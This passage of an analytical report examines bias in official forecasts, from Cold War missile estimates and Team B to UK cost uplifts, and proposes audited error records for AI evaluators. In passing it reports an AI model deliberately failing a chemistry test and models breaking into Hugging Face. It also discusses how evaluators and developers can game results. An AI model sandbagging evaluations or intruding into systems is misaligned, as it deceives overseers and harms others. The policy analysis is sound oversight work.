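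The agencies issued a new estimate in September 1999. They explain in the public version, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (Iran Watch's copy), that they took the commission's recommendations into account. They now judged that by 2015 the United States would "most likely" face intercontinental missiles from North Korea, "probably" from Iran and "possibly" from Iraq.

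Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, argues in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (2003) that the agencies changed their tone to placate Congress. He points to two changes in method. The agencies began dating a threat from the first flight test of a missile or space rocket, rather than from when a missile was ready for military use. They also emphasized what countries "could" do over what they were likely to do. Some of the agencies' own analysts objected that this gave too much weight to implausible missiles (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 1999).

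The new approach had a reasonable basis. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* argued that new missile powers did not need the long test programmes of the superpowers. Pakistan, for example, was able to answer an Indian missile test in April 1999 with two of its own within days because it was using proven foreign designs.

| Forecast | Outcome |
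|---|---|
| 1995: no new country able to reach the 48 states or Canada by 2010 | Correct |
| 1998: North Korea or Iran able to reach the United States about five years after deciding to | North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017 |
| 1999: North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong 2 that year | First test in 2006, which failed |
| 1999: intercontinental missiles by 2015 most likely from North Korea, probably from Iran, possibly from Iraq | None of the three had tested one by 2015 |

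The 1995 judgment that critics attacked as too reassuring turned out to be right, so the agencies had revised their forecasts to correct an error that nobody had established. GAO's complaint about the judgment's certainty is still valid, because the correct outcome doesn't show that the evidence justified that certainty.

The later forecasts are harder to score. The Rumsfeld Commission counted its five years from a decision that outsiders might not see. If North Korea had already decided by 1998, the forecast was about 14 years too early, but if it decided in 2012, the forecast was accurate. Thielmann acknowledges that the commission may have been wrong about intentions rather than speed. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission’s Predictions* defends the commission but accepts that the threats took more than 15 years to mature.

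The Taepo Dong 2 forecast was seven years too early, partly because North Korea suspended long-range tests. Whether the 2015 forecast was right depends on the definition of a threat. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, so it arguably became a threat in time by the looser 1999 standard, but not by the 1995 standard. Part of the swing between the two estimates came from this change in definition, so an auditor who compared them without noticing it would exaggerate the swing.

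### Blame or exposure

| Error that came to light | Later error in the other direction | Gap | New evidence in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile test expected too late (1957) | Missile gap, from late 1957 | Under a year | Sputnik and the first test |
| Missile gap (1961) | Launcher forecasts too low, from 1963 | Two years | Satellite photographs |
| Soviet missile accuracy thought too low (1970s) | Accuracy too high, from 1977 | A few years | Better test results |
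| Iraqi nuclear programme underestimated (1991) | Overestimated in 2002 | 11 years | Aluminium tubes |
| Missile threat supposedly underestimated (1998) | Missile dates too early in 1999 | One year | Taepo Dong 1 launch |

These five cases don't establish that exposing an error causes analysts to swing the other way, because in each case they also had new evidence that seemed to support the change. The list is also selective. A historian looking for reversals will find them, and even a forecaster who changes nothing will often follow a large miss with an error in the opposite direction. Other exposed errors led to no swing, such as the IMF's forecasts for its largest lending programmes, which remained too optimistic for a decade after its own evaluators reported the problem.

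None of the five swings followed the publication of a regular bias record, either. The agencies were reacting to a shock or to accusations of failure, and people who fear blame for one kind of error have a reason to prefer the other. A regular record might have weakened these reactions by showing how little one case proves. On the assumptions used earlier, a single error justifies a correction of only 20% of its size.

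This reply is plausible, but a record can cover only judgements whose outcomes are known. In 2002 nobody could confirm that the agencies had been right about Iraq's nuclear programme in the mid-1990s, so a record would still have shown mainly the failure of 1990. In 1999 the 1995 forecast still had 11 years to run. The record's publishers could have warned readers that it contained almost no results, but they could not have shown the successes that might have reassured them.

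The Gates review is also discouraging. It was careful and independent, and it used the history of other countries' missiles as a reference class, much as a bias record would. It was available 19 months before the Rumsfeld Commission reported. Even so, the agencies changed their approach after the commission's more alarming report, which Congress had ordered before the Gates panel finished. According to Thielmann, the Republican majority named six of the commission's nine members. A numerical record might be harder to set aside, but it would be subject to the same political pressures.

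AI evaluators may now be under similar pressure. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an evaluator had good reason to examine its precautions, but also a reason to flag more models just to avoid blame. Needless flags are rarely discovered, so such an overcorrection could last much longer than the missile gap did.

Comparing routine reports with scandals would help separate the two explanations. If exposure itself causes swings, forecasts made just after a routine accuracy report should lean further away from the published error than those made just before it. If blame causes them, routine reports should have little effect, and the swing should grow with the amount of criticism more than with the size of the error. The most informative cases would be large errors that attracted little blame and small ones that attracted a lot. Garthoff describes a partial example, in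 which the agencies badly underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force in the 1950s without any public outcry, and kept underestimating for years afterwards how many of those bombers would remain. So a large error doesn't cause a swing by itself, but this case can't show whether publicity without blame would.

Researchers would also have to rule out new evidence as the cause. They could compare analysts who saw the same information but faced different amounts of criticism. In February 2001, for instance, the State Department's intelligence bureau testified that only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with a new long-range missile that decade, and only if it resumed testing. The bureau had access to much the same evidence as the other agencies, so that evidence did not make their more alarming view inevitable.

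An experiment could test the question more directly by asking AI evaluators to judge models, some of which the organisers have given a dangerous property. After a practice round, one group of evaluators would get no feedback, another would privately receive a full record of its errors, a third would see that record published, and a fourth would be publicly criticised for missing a single dangerous model. All four would then judge the same new models. More false alarms in both the third and fourth groups would suggest that public exposure is enough to cause overcorrection, while an increase in the fourth alone would suggest that blame is the cause. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 35% would take about 140 independent judgments of harmless models in each group. Criticism in the experiment would be much milder than blame for a war or a catastrophe, so blame could still matter outside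 the laboratory even if the fourth group didn't change.

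## Gaming by forecasters, evaluators and their critics

Analysts who overcorrect are trying to be accurate. But the fifth premise, that publication doesn't spoil the record or the forecast, also has to hold for people who care more about how the record looks than about accuracy. Forecasters and evaluators can make their own records look better without improving their estimates, and critics can distort the records they compile about others.

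### Why average signed error is easy to game

Ames, the invented forecaster whose six benchmark forecasts were all too low, has an average signed error of −10 points. Suppose a regulator uses that figure to decide whom to consult. Ames could then try to improve it by finding a better method or by adding forecasts on questions nobody cares about.

| Ames's record | Forecasts | Average signed error | Average squared error |
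|---|---|---|---|
| The six important forecasts | 6 | −10 | 102 |
| With six accurate forecasts on trivial questions | 12 | −5 | 51 |
| With six trivial forecasts, each 10 points too high | 12 | 0 | 101 |
| With one trivial forecast, 60 points too high | 7 | 0 | 601 |

A forecaster can bring the average bias to zero by padding six trivial forecasts or making a single absurd one. The important forecasts are as bad as before, but a reader who trusts the zero will stop making the 10-point correction that made them useful. Even accurate answers to trivial questions halve the apparent bias.

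The squared error exposes the absurd forecast immediately. It doesn't expose the six padded ones, but it makes them costly, because accurate answers to the same questions would have cut the figure to 51. This is because squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score does the same for probabilities. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected score is

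p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Lower scores are better. The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is smallest when the report q equals the forecaster's belief p, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report 50% or 90%. Average signed error lacks this property. Its expected value on each question is q − p, so a forecaster whose past probabilities were too low can move their average toward zero by reporting probabilities higher than they believe.

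Proper scoring rules don't stop forecasters from choosing easy questions. An honest 50% forecast on a coin toss has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Adding honest forecasts on nine events that are 99% likely improves the expected average to about 0.03, with no gain in skill.

A proper score is also a weak deterrent to misreporting when a lot of money depends on the forecast. In the earlier example, a regulator orders safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20%. A developer that privately believes 25% and reports 5% avoids the safeguards and worsens its expected score by only 0.04. The score encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but an evaluator who never looked hard for a dangerous ability can honestly report that it probably isn't there.

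Testing calibration alone is weaker still. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) describes a proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated by randomising the stated chances of rain in a suitably complex way.

### How a known bias can distort honest advice

A record can also distort the estimates of someone who only wants readers to believe the truth. Suppose an evaluator used to score models 10 points too low, has since fixed the problem, and now believes a new model deserves a 60. The regulator knows the old record and will add 10 to whatever the evaluator reports, so the evaluator reports 50 to make the regulator believe 60. The auditor then records another error of −10, which gives the regulator a reason to keep adding 10 and the evaluator a reason to keep subtracting it.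 The bias now exists only because of the record, and it misleads anyone who reads the 50 without correcting it.

Forecasters who want to seem well informed have a different reason to shade their estimates. Suppose the consensus forecast for a benchmark is 50, one forecaster's private research points to 70, and the two deserve equal weight, so the honest forecast is 60. A reader who assumes honesty can infer that the research pointed to 70, and will later judge the forecaster by how close 70 was to the outcome. The forecaster expects the outcome to be 60, and so expects to look 10 points off. To look as if the research pointed to 60, the forecaster says 55, which is what an honest forecaster with that research would say.

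Readers eventually learn to expect forecasters to shade their forecasts. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani, 2006) concludes that the desire to be seen as a good forecaster then makes forecasts imprecise rather than shaded. In Marinovic and colleagues' version of the model, forecasters can credibly tell readers whether the outcome will be above or below the consensus, but not by how much.

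Contests have the opposite effect. If all the attention goes to whoever comes closest, forecasters near the consensus have to share it with many others, so they gain by standing out. With the numbers above and a very large field of competitors who all reason the same way, the contest model gives a forecast of about 62.4 instead of 60. A public league table of forecasters would therefore encourage exaggeration, even if it ranked them by a proper score.

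Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory experiment (*Looking into Crystal Balls*). As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. They also behaved in some ways that the standard theory doesn't predict, so its predictions about the direction of effects deserve more trust than its predictions about their exact size.

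In the 2001 article *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris studied advisers who fear looking biased rather than ignorant. To illustrate the logic, suppose that half of all models are dangerous, that an honest evaluator's test is right 80% of the time, and that an alarmist evaluator calls every model dangerous. The regulator thinks a particular evaluator is equally likely to be honest or alarmist.

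Suppose the evaluator is honest and the test indicates danger. If the evaluator warns of danger and the model proves dangerous, the regulator's belief that the evaluator is honest falls from 50% to 44%, because an alarmist was more likely than an honest evaluator to give that warning. If the model proves harmless, the belief falls to 17%. The evaluator can expect an average of 39% after a warning. Calling the model safe would raise the belief to 100%, since an alarmist never calls a model safe.

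A bias record full of false alarms makes the temptation stronger. If the record has convinced the regulator that the evaluator is 80% likely to be alarmist, another warning lowers the regulator's belief that the evaluator is honest from 20% to an expected 14%, while a reassuring verdict raises it to 100%. An honest evaluator who wants the regulator to listen when a much more dangerous model appears may therefore decide to clear this one. If every honest evaluator does so, only alarmists give warnings, and the regulator learns nothing about the model from either verdict.

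Real alarmists would sometimes call a model safe to seem honest, so an evaluator would gain less by giving that verdict. The temptation would shrink further if an auditor also counted the dangerous models that the evaluator had cleared. But whenever readers treat a verdict as evidence about its author, the author still has a reason to change it.

### The British Treasury's uplifts

Since 2003, the British Treasury has corrected the estimated costs of public projects for past bias, and planners know this. In 2002 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects from the previous two decades and measured how far final costs had exceeded the estimates. The Treasury used the average overrun for each type of project as the starting point for an "optimism bias" uplift, a percentage that planners add to their own estimate.

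| Type of project | Starting uplift on capital cost | Lowest uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

Planners may reduce the uplift as they show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns, such as a poorly defined project. This is reasonable, but it leaves much open to argument. The corrected cost of an unusual civil engineering project estimated at £100 million could be anywhere from £106 million to £166 million, depending on how well its planners make their case.

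In 2004 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI produced more precise uplifts for the Department for Transport. Adding 40% to a rail project's estimated cost was meant to give it a 50% chance of staying within budget, and adding 57% was meant to give it an 80% chance.

The uplifts have not always been large enough. Edinburgh's planners had a base estimate of about £255 million for a tram line, and the 57% uplift raised it to £400 million. The line cost £776 million, although the city built less of it than planned. One project isn't enough to discredit an 80% figure, but late estimates for roads had evidently still been running well below the final cost too. After a review of newer projects in 2020, the department raised its uplift for road schemes close to construction from 3% to 20%.

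Critics also say that planners absorb the extra money. Planners who expect a 44% uplift might cut a £100 million estimate to £85 million, so that the corrected cost is £122 million and the project looks affordable. The project would then probably overrun even the corrected budget. Alternatively, managers might spend whatever they are given, so the project finishes on budget and the uplift looks accurate, although the work could have cost less.

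The overruns in Edinburgh and on the roads suggest that a generous budget doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. They could reflect shaving or honest estimates of difficult work. A fall in overruns wouldn't have disproved absorption, because better estimates and wasteful spending both reduce overruns. A fairer test would compare the cost per kilometre of similar roads before and after the uplifts began, and check whether planners' own estimates fell when they learned of the correction.

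For AI, shaving is the greater danger. An evaluator can lower a reported probability in anticipation of a correction, but cannot spend it.

### Team B's record of other people's errors

A critic can bias a record by choosing which estimates to count. Even Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense who wanted each estimate compared with earlier ones, had a stake in the result. Pulcini recounts that in 1969 Laird told Congress that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, already carried several separately aimed warheads or soon would. The estimators disagreed with this claim, which helped to justify American missile defences. According to Garthoff, within a year or so everyone accepted that the disputed version had no such warheads.

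By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed that the estimates understated Soviet strength, and proposed that a rival group analyse the same data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted and offered an internal review of past estimates instead. This was apparently the review by Hewitt, Ashton and Milligan, which documented the underestimates of the 1960s. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) quotes the board's executive secretary as recalling that the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had "absolutely no option" but to accept the rival group. The review, a fairly careful record of bias, thus helped to bring about the rival group's much less careful one.

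Bush approved three outside panels. Two dealt with missile accuracy and air defence. The third, the one usually known as Team B, dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and Paul Nitze was an adviser. Its members included Daniel Graham, who had urged Colby in 1974 to respond to Wohlstetter's article. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) discloses that the organisers deliberately chose people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had, and that the panel had at most twelve weeks.

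The panel claimed to have found "persistent flaws" that remained through every change in the staff who drafted the estimates. The main one was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. An annex reviews the estimates from 1962 to 1975 and quotes some serious mistakes, such as the 1964 judgment that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles and bombers.

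The annex has obvious defects as a record of bias, though. It starts in 1962, so it leaves out the overestimates of the bomber gap and the missile gap. Many of the judgments it criticises concern Soviet intentions, which nobody could check. Team B also mentions that estimators in the 1960s projected a possible large deployment of missile defences, which never happened, but concludes that the estimates tended to minimise Soviet efforts in every field it examined.

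The panel's own forecasts turned out badly. The outcomes in the table are from Garthoff.

| Team B's view in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | 235 |
| The SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile would continue and gain multiple warheads | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| The Soviet Union might already have deployed new ways of detecting submarines | The threat never appeared |
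| The civilian economy was unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending, and kept it slow for nine years |

The panel's bomber forecast was more than double the actual number, or 265 aircraft too high. This overestimate has a log ratio of +0.76, slightly larger in size than the −0.67 for the underestimate in the highest missile forecast of the 1964 estimate, which the panel criticised.

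Garthoff, who found nearly all of the panel's criticisms wrong, was not a neutral judge, because he was an official involved in these debates. His involvement matters for his reading of Soviet intentions, but not for the number of bombers. He also concludes that the panel had little direct effect on the estimates, and that later changes that seemed to follow its advice came from new evidence.

The CIA had asked the panel to avoid "recriminations" about past estimates. Pipes replied that another estimate would be of little use if the agencies then returned to the same faulty methods. He compared the panel's work to the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster, which examined NASA's management as well as the failed part. This is a sound argument for keeping a record, but it doesn't justify giving the job to one side of the dispute.

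The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed in a separate statement. He argued that the purpose was to learn why the estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. Moynihan thought the fair test was how well each line of argument predicted and explained events, and the panel's forecasts failed that test.

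Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without deciding which side was right. Wallop was right that accuracy matters most, but in 1978 the bomber forecast still covered another six years, so the committee could judge only the procedure. It found that the two technical panels had a real exchange with the agencies and clearly contributed, while the panel on Soviet objectives had much less discussion with them about the broader issues. It seems safer to give critics narrow questions with evidence that both sides accept.

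In a letter replying to Pipes, the officer in charge of the 1976 estimate denied that the agencies had reversed their view under pressure, but gave the outside panels some credit for later estimates' greater attention to Soviet military doctrine. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, still defends the exercise. Its *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits the exercise with exposing mirror-imaging and argues that American analysts continue to make that mistake. Mirror-imaging was a real problem, but identifying it didn't make the panel's forecasts better.

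### Who gains from high and low estimates of AI

Many of the people who make, pay for or criticise estimates about AI have a stake in them, and the same group can benefit from estimates that are too high or too low.

| Group | Possible gain from a high estimate of ability or danger | Possible gain from a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Customers and investors see a powerful product | Earlier release with fewer safeguards |
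| Evaluators | More demand for testing, and less blame after an accident | Continued access to developers' models |
| Safety groups | Attention, donations and support for regulation | A reputation for restraint among sceptical officials |
| Investors | Higher valuations for AI companies | Less regulation of companies they own |

A developer may want the same model to score high on a programming benchmark and low on a test of biological weapons skills. Errors in these opposite directions would cancel out in a combined average. These incentives don't prove that anyone has acted on them. Company leaders' forecasts of AI progress, for instance, were only slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison.

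Evaluators can choose how hard to test, and so change a result greatly without reporting anything false. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is about 92%. A developer in a hurry could report the 5% figure and a campaign group the 92% figure. Both would be accurate, but readers would need to know the number of attempts to compare them. Weak elicitation usually has innocent causes, such as lack of time, so deliberate cases are hard to recognise.

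The clearest documented case of gaming concerns commercial rankings rather than safety. On the site LMArena, users vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overestimates a model's quality, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the true value on average. Meta also publicised the high ranking of a special chat version that differed from the one it released for download.

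The known cases in AI safety are more ambiguous. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer and its overstated account of its monitoring tests both favoured a reassuring conclusion, but neither error shows an intent to mislead. The AI Futures Project looked more accurate after it stopped counting some old predictions, but it announced the change. The unexpectedly high hacking scores published in 2025 are some evidence against the suspicion that companies hide alarming results.

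The AI system being tested can also game an evaluation, as o3 did when it deliberately failed a chemistry test. The result can then be wrong without any person intending it, and a rule aimed only at people wouldn't prevent that.

### Countermeasures and their costs

| Form of gaming | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling important errors with trivial ones | A separate average for each subject, with the questions chosen in advance | Fewer cases in each average |
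| Choosing easy questions | The same questions for every source | Less use of each source's special knowledge |
| Adjusting a forecast to repair the record | A proper score printed beside the signed error | Two numbers for readers to understand |
| Allowing for the reader's expected correction | A statement of what the source believes before any adjustment | Hard to verify |
| Shading toward the consensus | Anonymous forecasts | No record for individual forecasters |
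| Testing with too little effort | A minimum budget and re-tests by a second team | Computing time, staff and access to models |
| Publishing the best of many results | Registration of every test before it begins | Delay, and disclosure of unreleased products |
| Absorbing an uplift | An outside body holds the extra money and releases it for proven need | Slower decisions during construction |
| Selecting a rival's worst errors | A list of cases that both sides accept before scoring | Long negotiations, and possibly no agreement |

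Averaging each subject separately is easy but weakens the evidence. If a source's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 40 independent forecasts has a standard error of about 3 points. If those forecasts are split into four subjects of ten each, each subject's average has a standard error of about 6 points, and a lean of 8 points that was easy to see in the whole record could be due to chance.

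Minimum budgets are harder to set, because a developer can spend the required amount on unpromising methods. A better safeguard is a second team with an incentive to find the danger, perhaps a payment for each ability the first team missed. That team would have a reason to exaggerate, so someone else would have to confirm its findings.

Anonymity conflicts with the purpose of a bias record. Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with named ones to detect strategic reporting. An auditor could similarly ask each source for a sealed forecast before it publishes one. The difference would show how much the source had shaded its public forecast. But forecasters who expected the auditor to publish their sealed forecasts by name would shade those too, so the auditor could report only the group's average difference.

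## What rules and reports require now, and what a workable record would contain

Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice for AI have to forecast when their models will become more dangerous, but nobody has to check those forecasts afterwards. Other disclosures in late 2026 have a similar gap. Developers and evaluators often admit individual mistakes, but they rarely tally them or say whether the mistakes tend to overstate or understate risk.

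### Who discloses past errors

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it complies with European and Californian law, treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later get more out of the model. This implies that OpenAI's tests tend to underestimate capabilities, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much or give past cases. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it merely couldn't rule this out. Its danger ratings may therefore be too high even if its test results are too low.

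Disclosures of individual errors are more specific. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had not caught. The company suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The evaluations were too reassuring in this case, but readers can't tell how many similar evaluations were right.

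OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers should need such documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents, which explain particular failures. A safety case would also be a good place for a bias record, because the strength of an argument that relies on evaluations depends on how reliable those evaluations have proved.

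Public records of past forecasts vary widely in quality. The AI Futures Project reported the direction of the errors in the 2025 AI forecasting survey and named the questions on which its own staff did worst. Two staff members did worst on machine learning research and a third on software problems, and all three had expected too much progress. Eli Lifland took part in the survey and also decided how the questions resolved and how to score them, so Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Disclosing this was right, but an audited record would need a scorer who was not also a participant.

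The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. Its introduction and footer don't list who runs it. It labels its verdicts "AI-assisted editorial assessment" and calculates a hit rate, which doesn't show the direction of the misses. Some of its scoring is generous. It counts Aschenbrenner's prediction of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 as confirmed by adding up all the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though their cloud businesses sell much more than AI. In the scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay mentioned earlier, actual AI revenue was meaningfully lower than forecast.

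| Source | What it discloses about its own errors | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Single misses, and an assumption that tests understate ability | Yes, but not the size |
| Anthropic | Corrections to particular statements and incident counts | Readers can work it out case by case |
| METR | Old and new time horizons side by side | Readers can calculate it |
| UK AISI | Revised estimates of the pace of progress | Yes, for a few estimates |
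| AI Futures Project | Survey results and grades for its own scenario | Yes |
| AI Prophecy Index | Nothing, since it scores other people | No |

### What the law asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it divide each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. They must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain their assumptions.

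A template framework from METR includes such estimates too. OpenAI's public framework has three tiers each for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but no dates. The public version is only a summary, and the Code lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from summaries. OpenAI may have given dates privately to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

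Developers must also gather information that could improve their dates, reassess their frameworks at least once a year and log every change. But the Code doesn't require anyone to compare an old date with the outcome. A developer could predict in 2026 that it would reach a tier in 2028, reach it in 2027, replace the estimate with one for the next tier, and still comply. Its error of +1 year would not appear anywhere, even though the AI Office would have unredacted copies of both versions.

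The Code comes closest to requiring a track record in its rule on safety margins. When developers decide that a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for the limitations of their assessments and describe it in their reports to the AI Office. The Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A developer can hardly allow for past accuracy without measuring it, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for the measurements. But because past accuracy is only an example, a developer could argue that it had allowed for other limitations instead.

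The AI Office could also compile a record of the tier dates. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters of the Code complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow the AI frontier, and asked for a foresight unit. Such a unit could keep the record. The drafters expected the rules to cover about five to 15 developers. Ten developers that each gave dates for four risks would produce 40 forecasts at a time. If the errors in each pair of forecasts had a correlation of 0.2, the 40 would contain about as much information as four or five independent forecasts.

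The developers also decide when they have reached a tier. If a company declares a tier reached because it can't rule it out, the declared date may be earlier than the true one, and a sound forecast will look too late. The record should therefore show whether the company declared the tier on evidence or as a precaution.

Evidence from real use could provide outcomes for checking other estimates. The CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the AI Office discussed using this evidence alongside pre-release evaluations. An auditor with this data could compare how often a model misbehaved in tests and in real use.

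California's SB 53, in effect since January, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model, and to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require them to forecast when dangers will arise or to score their past assessments. California is still deciding how to implement the law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that its decisions will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A developer could easily add a record of past bias to its transparency report, next to the new risk assessment.

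Hashim and colleagues describe three federal proposals, and none of the provisions they describe would score past evaluations. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the regulator would need to record its own decisions as well as the developers' estimates. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, where they would be well placed to re-test preserved models if the law gave them the time.

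### Proposals for auditors

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed to "embedded" assessments, which give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Regular reports would produce the dated judgments that a record needs, but GovAI's main recommendations don't include scoring those judgments later.

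Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closer, because it would have evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. However, a safety claim usually sets only a minimum, such as that a developer's monitoring catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts. That claim is false and too reassuring if the true figure is 85%, but it is true if the figure is 99%, so a record of such claims can show only errors toward reassurance. If the developer also had to give a best estimate, such as 92%, the error would be +7 points (too reassuring) in the first case and −7 points (too cautious) in the second, and the record could show bias in either direction.

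Other proposals concern who may audit and how. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help with industry standards but says the institute will not seek to mandate them. Either the bills or the institute's work on standards could include a standard format for recording past errors.

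Developers' commitments on risk analysis are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded their published frameworks, giving them a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A framework that combined the best commitments from every developer would still score only 39%. These grades cover what companies promise to do and don't measure whether their risk estimates are right.

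### A sample record

Suppose an invented evaluator, Corwin, estimates that a new model can solve 55% of a fixed set of hacking tasks. It attaches this record:

| Quantity | Estimates | Resolved | Signed error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on hacking tasks, all | 14 | 10 | −8 points on average | −14 to −2 |
| Score on hacking tasks, before July 2026 | 9 | 6 | −12.7 points on average | −20 to −6 |
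| Score on hacking tasks, since July 2026 | 5 | 4 | −1 point on average | −6 to +4 |
| Whether a model has a planted ability | 40 | 40 | 5 of 20 missed, 3 of 20 false alarms | 9–49% missed, 3–38% false alarms |
| Date a developer reaches its next risk tier | 5 | 2 | +6 months and +12 months | Too few to calculate |
| Verdict that catastrophic risk is low | 6 | 0 | None | None |

The notes below the table cover what the numbers leave out:

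| Field | Corwin's entry |
|---|---|
| Questions and dates | A list of all 65 estimates, each with its date, the rule for resolving it and the outcome if known |
| Scorer | A second organisation, which re-tests preserved models with a budget set in advance |
| Unresolved | Four hacking scores await a re-test, and one date forecast is already four months overdue |
| Large errors and their causes | −25 points in March 2026, because a time limit cut off a third of the model's attempts |
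| Changes of method | Time limit tripled in July 2026 |
| Already corrected | Nothing added to the new estimate of 55% |

The division by date matters most for the new estimate. Most of the bias in the overall average of −8 came from the old time limit. Since July the average error has been −1, which is well within chance, so the reader should leave Corwin's estimate at about 55%. A reader who saw only the overall average would raise it to 63%.

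The full list keeps Corwin from leaving out embarrassing cases, and because an outsider does the scoring, Corwin can't excuse them either. Errors on different subjects are in separate rows so that they don't cancel out. The intervals show how little can be concluded from four cases. The record includes the overdue forecast because the two resolved forecasts both gave dates that were too late, and on their own they would suggest that Corwin always expects progress to be slower than it is.

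Explaining the cause of a large error helps readers judge whether it will recur, but an evaluator can also use the explanation as an excuse. Corwin's −25 should therefore stay in the average for the old method, however good the explanation. The last field prevents readers from correcting a result that the evaluator has already corrected. If Corwin had already added 5 points to its result, it would have to say so here and print the original figure of 50%.

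The bottom row of the first table may be the most important. It shows a regulator that Corwin has judged the risk of catastrophe to be low six times and that nobody knows whether those judgments were right. Without that row, Corwin's good recent results on hacking tasks could make them seem better supported than they are.

### Objections to keeping a record

The shortage of cases is the hardest objection to answer. Corwin's record supports a numerical correction for only one of its four quantities, and only under a method Corwin no longer uses. Listing cases without averaging them avoids false precision but still leaves the regulator with little evidence. Pooling evaluators' records would help with test scores, but not much with verdicts about catastrophe, because hardly any of those resolve for any evaluator.

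Critics can also object that methods and staff change so often that a past record doesn't reflect how an organisation works now. Corwin could partly solve this by applying its new method to the six models from before July that the second organisation has already re-tested. The new method would then immediately have ten results instead of four. The testers would have to work without knowing the earlier results. Staff turnover is harder to handle when an estimate depends on personal judgment. In those cases, the record should at least include the dates when the people responsible left.

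Confidentiality is a problem when an outcome reveals something about an unreleased product. Publishing only the error may not hide the outcome. If Corwin has published an estimate of 55% and later reports an error of −8 percentage points, anyone can work out that the true score was 63%. Corwin could instead publish averages for groups of several models and give the full list to a regulator, much as the EU Code allows a public summary alongside an unredacted report.

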